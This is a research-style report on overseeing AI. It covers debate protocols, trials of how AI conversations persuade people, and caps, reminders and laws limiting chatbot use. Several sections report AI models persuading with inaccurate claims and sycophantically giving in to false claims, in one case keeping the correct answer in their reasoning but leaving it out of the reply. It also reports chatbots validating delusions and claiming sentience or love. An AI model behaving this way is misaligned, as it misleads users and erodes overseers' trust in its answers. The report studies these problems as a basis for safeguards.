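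In the RSA-2048 case, the estimator knows that at least one of the two statements is false but not which, so it might give each a probability of 50%. The prover has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Since the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, it can only guess. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate itself.

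An honest prover is in a better position, because if the estimator gives a low probability to a subclaim that the prover can establish, the prover can show why that number is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a prover can win against any estimator if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

Without that condition, the estimator could defeat good arguments by slightly doubting every step. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all true and all needed, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion gets a probability of only 37%. The prover would have to win a dispute about the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which is hopeless with human judges. If the conclusion needed only any 900 of the steps, doubts that small wouldn't matter. To cast doubt on the conclusion, the estimator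 would have to lower the probabilities by several percentage points on average, and the prover could challenge that.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a stable argument to good test coverage in code review. No single test proves that a program works, but a reviewer can believe that it does because many tests pass, even if she distrusts a few of them.

The protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. An honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, using not much more computation than the prover. Rejecting a true answer is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it would mean losing some of the answers people wanted a capable AI for.

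The original version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A larger group of authors corrected it in a July 2026 revision. Barnes commented that the technical work had really impressed her, but people in the discussion disagreed about how reassuring it should be. One participant suggested that obfuscation should now be a worry only about rejecting true answers, not about accepting false ones, and also raised the possibility that honest estimators exist in theory but take too many resources to be practical.

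The proofs also assume that human judges answer each small question correctly, and they cover questions whose right answer, yes or no, has a checkable proof. Ought's judges were often wrong about a single step even when they had all the evidence for it, and the man deciding about his mother may have a question with no such proof.

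## Does a longer conversation with an AI change minds more?

An overseer understands much less through a narrow channel, so it matters how much the channel reduces the AI's influence. The usual argument for capping chatbot conversations is that the more people talk with a chatbot, the more it influences them.

The most direct test would randomly assign people to two, five or ten exchanges with the same AI and compare how much their opinions change. There don't seem to be any trials that do this, or that randomize how many minutes people talk to the AI. Researchers have compared conversations to single messages, and a few have limited how much the AI writes.

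### One message or a whole conversation

The largest comparison is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. People rated how far they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that tried to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. They had to complete at least two exchanges and could have up to ten. On average they had seven, although they received no extra pay for continuing.

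Other participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading its message did, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. These are the 41% and 52% gains mentioned earlier, so the message alone must have moved people by about seven points, roughly 70% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation and 66% of the effect of a GPT-4.5 one.

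Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain in persuasion from conversation. They ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view. Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background and politics. Others had a six-turn chat in which the AI either gave arguments or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that leads people to find their own reasons to change.

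The two messages and the argumentative chat had similar effects, though the researchers had expected both kinds of chat to persuade people more than either kind of message. Most shifts were between 2.5 and 4 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no reliable effect.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. If conversation had increased their effects by 41%, the gain would have been 1.0 to 1.6 points, mostly too small for them to detect. They can rule out a gain of three points in their own setting, but not a 41% gain.

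Argyle and colleagues' conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most compared with an average of nine in the British study, and they used an older model on two issues that sharply divide Americans. The researchers checked that the core arguments were much the same in the messages and the chats. In the British study, the AI probably said much more over seven turns than fits into 200 words. That study therefore measures the combined effect of conversation and extra content, while Argyle and colleagues come closer to testing conversation alone.

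### More facts, and less accurate ones

Part of the British study suggests that the extra content matters. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from psychology, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

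The researchers then counted 466,769 claims that someone could check, such as a statistic or a date. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, and each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more shift. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

This evidence is weaker than the random assignment of strategies might suggest, because the number of claims the AI made was not randomly assigned, and a strategy that produces more claims may persuade people for other reasons too. With only eight strategies to compare, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

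Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and stated reasons, mattered much less, adding only about 0.4 points. One reason to fear long conversations is that the AI can adapt to the listener, and here some forms of adaptation added little. But the AI could respond to each reply in every conversation, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of that kind of adaptation.

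The AI's claims became less accurate as it became more persuasive. A fact-checking AI, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all the claims accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups moved people 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical one. They also produced about 22 claims per conversation instead of about six, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

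The false claims may be a side effect of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than a model told to use real information. That test was weak because that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### When the AI has to write like a person

The best test of a limit on the AI's output comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3, or 9.7 after practising against the AI. The unrestricted AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, and no individual human scored higher.

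In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral chat, and fundraisers who had collected for similar causes raised them by 7 pence.

When the AI had to write at a debater's length and speed, its output fell from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to roughly 350, and from about 37 checkable claims to about 12. Its influence fell proportionally less, from 13.8 points to 9.7, so it kept about 70% of its effect.

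Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their enjoyment and their sense that it understood them fell by only about half as much. This fits the idea that the restriction worked mainly by reducing information. The 90-second delay before each reply may also have helped by giving people time to think of objections, but nobody has tested a delay on its own.

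The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies an increase from about three to fewer than five. They then did as well as a restricted AI that made 12. They may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

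### Shorter replies about a vaccine

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested a limit on the length of a chatbot's messages. They recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, or who weren't sure whether their children had been. One group chatted with GPT-4o in its usual style for at least three minutes. A second chatted with a version told to be conversational and use at most three sentences per message. A third spent at least three minutes reading government leaflets of about 600 words, and a fourth received nothing.

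The usual chatbot wrote 821 words on average, and the short-message one wrote 373 over more exchanges. Both made parents more willing to vaccinate than parents who had received nothing. The gain was 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary) for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the short-message one, or about 69% as much.

The uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, so chance could explain some or all of the difference. The researchers also changed the chatbot's tone along with its length. Still, the result does not support the idea that the number of exchanges is what matters.

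The leaflets were static and identical for everyone in the same country, yet they did at least as well as either chatbot, with a gain of 0.53. A 600-word text can hold three times as much as the 200-word messages in the British study, so some of conversation's advantage there may come from comparing it with a very short text.

### People who choose to talk for longer

If a company's chat records showed that people who talk for longer change their minds more, that would be weak evidence that a cap on conversation length protects users, because people choose how long to talk. As an invented example, suppose that half of a chatbot's users are curious about a topic, stay for eight exchanges and shift their views by ten points. The other half are bored, leave after two exchanges and shift by four. The records would show larger shifts in longer conversations, but if the curious users had already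 shifted the full ten points by the second exchange, a cap at two exchanges would not reduce anyone's shift.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because someone who strongly disagrees may argue for ten exchanges without changing their view at all. Participants in the British study decided when to stop, so comparing its long and short conversations would have both problems.

A few studies have looked for a link between length and influence without controlling length. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people consulted Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, whose typical first replies ranged from 87 to 191 words. The number of words people received did not predict how far their priorities among values shifted, though the study could have missed a modest link. People who had a conversation also spent nearly four minutes longer on that stage than people who didn't, so the researchers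 couldn't separate the effect of talking from that of the extra time.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also reports no link between the length of an AI's answers and the study's measure of persuasion. But the researchers varied how warm and how personalized the AI was, which also changed the length of its answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), word count explained part of the AI's lead over paid human persuaders when the researchers considered it alone, but not once they included other explanations.

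*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of a persuasive text, and longer texts generally persuaded more. The audience was AI models, though, so the result is more relevant to an overseer who relies on AI helpers than to a person chatting with a bot.

### Correcting false beliefs

The features that make an AI persuasive can also help people. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. An AI summed up the belief in one statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later, according to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025).

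To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI wanted to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In one version they instructed the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. In another they told it to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive", which roughly halved their length. A second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message. The effect remained in all of these versions.

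Of the limits in the study, only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially reduced its influence. That version could still say the theory was false, but it had to rely on other means, such as rapport or stories. This instruction is a form of cap on claims, set at zero.

The null result for shorter replies is tentative because the group was small. The researchers planned for about 150 people in each changed version, which would usually be enough to detect a halving of the effect, but the short-reply version had only 137. A 30% reduction, like those in the other trials, could easily have gone undetected. The comparison with a single message is more informative because it had 364 people in one group and 336 in the other.

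That single message was also tailored to each participant, because the AI had already received their account of the belief and their reasons for it. The AI could therefore answer those reasons in its first reply, which may have left little for later rounds to add.

An AI can use the same method to push people the other way. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Across four studies, the AI wrote about 820 to 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. A word cap would restrict the AI equally whether it argued for or against the theory.

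### Which quantity to cap

The table sets out how much influence remained after each limit. The percentages are calculated from the published effects.

| Trial | Without the limit | With the limit | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | Up to ten exchanges | One 200-word message | About 70% |
| The same study, GPT-4.5 | Up to ten exchanges | One 200-word message | About 66% |
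| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 1,900 words, instant replies | About 350 words, human speed | About 70% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 821 words | 373 words, more conversational | About 69% |
| Argyle and colleagues | Six exchanges | One message | No clear loss |
| Costello and colleagues | Dialogue | One tailored message, or replies half as long | No clear loss |

Four of these figures are so close to each other partly by coincidence, because the limits were quite different and each figure is uncertain. But in every trial, most of the influence remained under a limit that many users would find severe.

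A cap on exchanges has the least support. The unrestricted AI in the comparison with debaters made 37 claims in six to seven exchanges, so a cap of thirty would not have affected it. A cap of one exchange would have more effect, but an AI could compensate by writing a longer message. The number of exchanges might matter more for an AI that persuades people gradually over a long conversation, which none of these trials tested.

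A cap on words has better evidence behind it, and software can enforce it easily. Instructions to the AI are less reliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to write about as much as a debater, some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to reset the target every day to get the average right. As with the oracles, a cap on each message also needs a cap on the total.

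Capping claims would target the best predictor of opinion change, but it would be harder to enforce. A person or another AI would have to decide what counts as a claim, and a persuader could switch to stories or vague statements that nobody can check. The debaters moved people by more than eight points with only a few claims per conversation. Claims may also matter less for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information did less to prompt political action.

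A limit on claims would also do the most damage to honest uses. The conspiracy dialogues worked by supplying evidence, and they still worked when the AI's replies were half as long. A tight cap on claims would therefore remove the evidence that helps correct a false belief, while a cap on words might do little harm.

Checking claims for accuracy instead would not restrict an honest AI. It would remove lies, which is worth doing for its own sake, but would probably not reduce influence much. In the most persuasive conditions of the British study, 70% of about 22 claims were accurate. Removing the inaccurate ones would leave about 15, still far more than the six in a typical conversation, and a persuader can choose true facts selectively.

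Much of the influence also fades over time, even without a cap. A month after the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations after about four and a half months. After 45 days, parents who had talked to either vaccine chatbot were no more willing to vaccinate than the untreated group. The lasting change in conspiracy beliefs is an exception.

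Limiting the length of a single conversation therefore mostly guards against a temporary effect, which could still be serious if someone has to vote, sign a contract or choose a care home the next day. Nearly all of these trials measured one conversation per topic, but people who use a chatbot every day can repeat a conversation before the effect of the last one wears off.

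## Does judgment get worse over long or repeated use?

Repeated use could do harm in two ways. The AI might behave worse as a conversation grows, for example by agreeing with claims it would have corrected at the start. The person's judgment might also get worse, even if the AI's behavior doesn't change. Capping the length of conversations is a better remedy for the first problem than the second, because someone who starts a new conversation keeps the beliefs they formed in the old one.

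### Does the AI get worse?

OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement gives no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, but this is the company's own measurement.

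Independent researchers have mostly studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user against the evidence. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long AI models hold a correct position against a user who is wrong. A second AI played the user and opened with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. It was instructed never to concede, and it disputed every correction with a new argument for up to 25 turns. The researchers counted a collapse when the model stated the false claim as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions on which each model had collapsed, including the two to eight that it got wrong at the first turn.

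| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

The same models held out better on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, with 20% to 62% collapsing by turn 25.

These totals can only rise, even if the AI is no more likely to give in at turn 25 than at turn 2. To find out whether the AI weakens, we have to look at how often it gives in during conversations where it hasn't yet done so. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 25 of the 100 questions in the first five turns, on 20 of the remaining 75 (27%) in the next five, and on 8 of the remaining 55 (15%) in the five after that. The other three models were also less likely to give in during turns 11 to 15 than during turns 6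 to 10, perhaps because they had already given in on the questions where they were weakest.

Nothing here suggests that models suddenly become unreliable after a certain number of turns. Most of the collapses happened within ten turns, and a cap of thirty would have prevented none of them. A cap of five would have prevented many, but the models would still have given in on a quarter to a half of the questions.

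How the user argues also affects the results. With a fixed script in place of the improvising user, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the questions by turn five instead of 50%. Emotional appeals weakened the models' position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic, although the simulated user chose when to use each tactic. Few real users would argue for 25 turns. An AI judged the replies, and it agreed with a human on 88% of a sample.

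Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues checked this reasoning at the moment of collapse. It still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left it out of the reply. The model still had the right answer, so the user could probably get it by asking again in a new conversation.

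### Long histories and short summaries

An AI might also become more agreeable just because it has a lot of earlier conversation to draw on. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, sending it 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five AI models ten accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the person giving the account had been wrong. Members of an online forum had already judged that person at fault in all ten, so a reply that found no fault counted as sycophantic.

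With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault 30% of the time. Adding a student's full conversation history raised this rate by 12 percentage points, while adding a short AI-written profile based on that history raised it by 45. The gap between the two increases was similar for Claude Sonnet 4 (2 and 33 points) and smaller for GPT-4.1 Mini (4 and 16). For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the rate by 25 points and the profile made no reliable difference. Neither reliably changed the rate for GPT-5.1.

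Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the history itself. Other evidence also suggests that length matters less than content. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes 80,433 trials by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, in which longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in smaller models. Whether the earlier conversation was mostly agreement or mostly correction made a much larger difference.

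### Four weeks of daily use

The largest experiment on how repeated use affects people lasted four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use. They did not measure judgment directly, though a person who depends on a chatbot may be less ready to doubt it.

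The effects in the randomized comparisons were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned to voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than those assigned to text, by at most 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

Comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any harm a design does by getting people to use it longer. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

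The finding most relevant to time limits is only a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But people chose how long to use the chatbot, and those having a bad month may have used it more.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw other people less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants' scores at the start predicted their final scores much better than the type of chatbot did. Those who began one point lonelier than others ended about 0.88 points lonelier.

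The trial can't show whether harm rises steadily with time or starts after a threshold, because the researchers fitted straight lines, which would hide a threshold. The average participant also used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the results don't cover people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Records of real use include much longer conversations, but involve no random assignment. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, which the researchers classified with AI tools. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In 0.048% (about one in 2,100), the person showed signs of having adopted a distorted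 belief, such as acting on it.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. A man's conversation about his mother's care would be in one of the riskier categories.

Claude distorted beliefs more often by validating what people already thought than by inventing facts. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, and users typically sought it out and built on it. They also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some of the longest conversations may therefore be long because the user likes being agreed with. If so, a cap on length would interrupt something the user wants, and the user would have good reason to start again.

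The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone over weeks. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed a much smaller group, 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

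After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the remaining conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the remaining conversation was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common among people who would have kept talking anyway. The sample consists entirely of people who came to harm, so it can't show how many others had equally long conversations without harm.

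*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs, concludes that harm often comes from sustained reinforcement rather than any single reply. Some of the conversations it draws on seem to have begun as role-play or fiction. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that the chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals.

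### How an agreeable AI can mislead a careful person

Someone might think that only vulnerable or careless people get drawn into false beliefs like this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model in which the user reasons perfectly from what the chatbot tells him and can still be led astray. Their example is about vaccines, but it works equally well for the man with the difficult decision. Suppose he is unsure whether his mother is still safe living at home, and in fact she isn't. Each round of conversation has four steps:

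1. He tells the AI which way he is leaning. The more strongly he believes something, the more likely he is to say it.
2. The AI looks at two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The AI tells him one fact. An impartial AI picks at random. A sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what he just said, or makes one up if neither does.
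4. He adjusts his belief by exactly as much as the fact deserves, assuming that the AI picked it impartially.

Each fact that suggests she is safe should multiply his odds of her being safe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If he starts at 50% and hears one such fact after another, his confidence rises to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 88%. It reaches 98.9% after 11 facts and 99.2% after 12. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when someone becomes at least 99% sure of something false, because a person that confident might act on it.

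The AI has no view of its own about his mother, so if he happens to say first that she isn't safe, it will support that instead. His early remarks have a large influence because each reply makes him more likely to repeat them. In simulations of 100 rounds with a fully sycophantic AI, half of the users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were more common than with an impartial AI.

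The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to limit the AI to true facts, which reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the AI could still choose which facts to mention. The second was to make users aware that the AI might be sycophantic and let them estimate how much. This also helped, but an AI that flattered them about half the time still misled some of them, just as the judge who knows the prosecutor's rule still convicts innocent people. An AI that flattered more often was easier to detect, and users learned to ignore it. Spirals still occurred with both remedies together, and an AI limited to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could make facts up. The researchers suspect this is because selective truth is harder to detect.

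The AI in the model behaves the same way in every round, so the person's judgment can get worse even if the AI doesn't. The model doesn't estimate how often real people spiral, because the 60% and 40% are arbitrary and the simulated user has no other source of information and never leaves.

### Would a cap on turns stop the spiral?

In this model, a cap on replies works well within a single conversation. The man needs at least 12 replies to reach 99%, so he can't reach it with a cap of 11. With a cap of 12 and a fully sycophantic AI, he would reach it about 9% of the time.

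But he can come back the next day with the belief he left with. The AI in the model needs no memory of the earlier conversation, because it responds only to what he has just said. If a cap allows six replies a day and all of them agree with him, he ends the first day at 92% and the second above 99%. The cap spreads the replies over two days instead of one afternoon, but he reaches that level of belief after the same number of replies.

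The delay helps only if he learns something during it. Suppose he reads impartial facts of the same quality between conversations. Six out of ten point towards the truth and four away from it, so five facts move him, on average, one step back towards the truth. He would need about 30 of them to undo six agreeing replies. A doctor who examined his mother and was right 95% of the time could do it with one opinion, which would change his odds by a factor of 19, compared with about 11 for the six replies. A cap that sends people to someone who knows the facts could therefore stop a spiral, while one that leaves them alone until the next day would only slow it.

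In the model, steady influence can also cause sudden harm. The first reply raises the man's confidence by ten percentage points and the twelfth by less than half a point, so most of the change comes early. But if he cancels the care home place only when he is 99% sure, nobody around him will notice anything until the twelfth reply.

An AI that tells only true facts gives rise to a different kind of threshold. If the man says his mother is safe, at least one of the two facts will support him 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If he says she isn't, one will support him 84% of the time. Whether he drifts towards the truth or away from it therefore depends on how often he says each. With an AI that always picks a supporting fact when it can, the two tendencies balance when he is about 71% sure that she is safe. Below that he tends to drift back towards the truth, and above it he tends to become more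 and more wrong. (The 71% follows from the 60% and 40% and would change with them.)

A cap on the number of turns would treat both cases the same way, even though someone who arrives undecided would probably benefit from a long conversation with such an AI and someone who arrives fairly convinced of a falsehood could be harmed by a short one.

### What a new conversation resets

A new conversation resets some things, because the AI no longer has the user's earlier arguments in its context. In the *SPINE* experiment, the models gave the wrong answer to only 2% to 8% of the false-premise questions at the first turn. If long conversations weaken an AI's safeguards, starting again should restore them too.

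A memory feature can undo part of this. Many chatbots keep a summary of what they learn about a user and use it in later conversations. In the experiment with the students, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini became much more agreeable with a short summary than with the full history. For these models, starting a new conversation with memory switched on might lead to more sycophancy than continuing the old one.

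Users can also carry an old conversation into a new one themselves. One person studied by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations and kept improving it. Others performed rituals or used coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot, and many feared that someone would erase it. A forced restart might make that fear worse.

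Half of these people's conversations had 14 messages or fewer, about seven exchanges, although some very long ones raised the average to 82. A cap of thirty exchanges would not have affected most of the conversations. A limit on total use over days or weeks would better match their pattern of use, since some users sent tens of thousands of messages within a few months.

Another option is to change how the AI responds when a conversation starts to go wrong. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that language associated with delusions became more common over repeated exchanges, but that adjusting the AI's replies to the state of the conversation could counter this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces safeguards with a similar purpose, which look for signs of risk that build up over time. Such safeguards don't depend on the number of turns,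 but they require the AI or a monitor to recognize that someone's beliefs are becoming distorted, which is difficult when every reply is true and the user seems pleased.

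## What happened when companies and governments limited AI conversations?

Microsoft capped the length of chatbot conversations in February 2023, soon after it opened a public preview of the AI chatbot in its Bing search engine. In one long session, a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires, and it declared its love for him and told him that he and his wife didn't love each other, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or, if provoked, give unhelpful replies in the wrong tone.

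Microsoft then allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap was therefore far below the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble, and by its figures most people would hardly notice it.

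Some users noticed the limits at once, and five days later Microsoft wrote that many wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). On 8 March the session limit rose from eight turns to ten, with a daily limit of 120 (Neowin, 2023). The limits were 20 and 200 by the end of the month (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023) and later reached 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Within about six weeks, Microsoft was allowing sessions longer than the 15 questions it had warned about.

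At each of these steps, the daily limit allowed at least ten full sessions, so the caps restricted the length of each conversation much more than the total time people could talk to the AI. Such limits are suited to addressing a fault in the AI, because a new session clears the conversation that confused it.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published figures on how often Bing misbehaved before and after the cap. Its engineers were improving the system during the same weeks, so it's hard to say how much the cap helped.

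### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them made by other users. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would lower over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The company said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

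This limit was much stricter than Microsoft's because a teenager couldn't continue by starting a new session. The characters remained, and the company promised teenagers other ways to use them, such as making videos and stories. It also planned to check ages with its own model and outside tools. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how well the age checks would work.

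Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists 25 November as the date open-ended chat ended. There don't seem to be any public figures on what the teenagers did next, such as how many stopped using chatbots or moved to another one.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT and Claude

In August 2025, OpenAI took a gentler approach and began showing ChatGPT users a message during long sessions that asks whether "this is a good time for a break" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). It didn't define a "long session". It promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural (9to5Mac, 2025, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*).

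In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it doesn't want to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder that ends tonight's session doesn't lower that last measure if the user comes back tomorrow.

OpenAI introduced parental controls around the same time. Parents can switch off ChatGPT's memory for a teenager's account, which may matter more than the reminders. Jain and colleagues found that stored profiles made some of the models they tested more agreeable, though they didn't test ChatGPT's own memory feature.

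Anthropic leaves the limit to the user. In Claude's settings, people can choose how much time they want to spend in a day before a reminder appears, and can mark certain hours as "quiet", when opening the app brings up a message. "Neither is a hard lock", according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, and users can snooze or dismiss the reminder. The daily reminder counts the whole day's use across devices, which a limit on single sessions doesn't do. The settings also let people decide in advance, when they aren't in the middle of a conversation.

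### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions" (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The requirement applies to adults as well as children. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break, although the state's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting, presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

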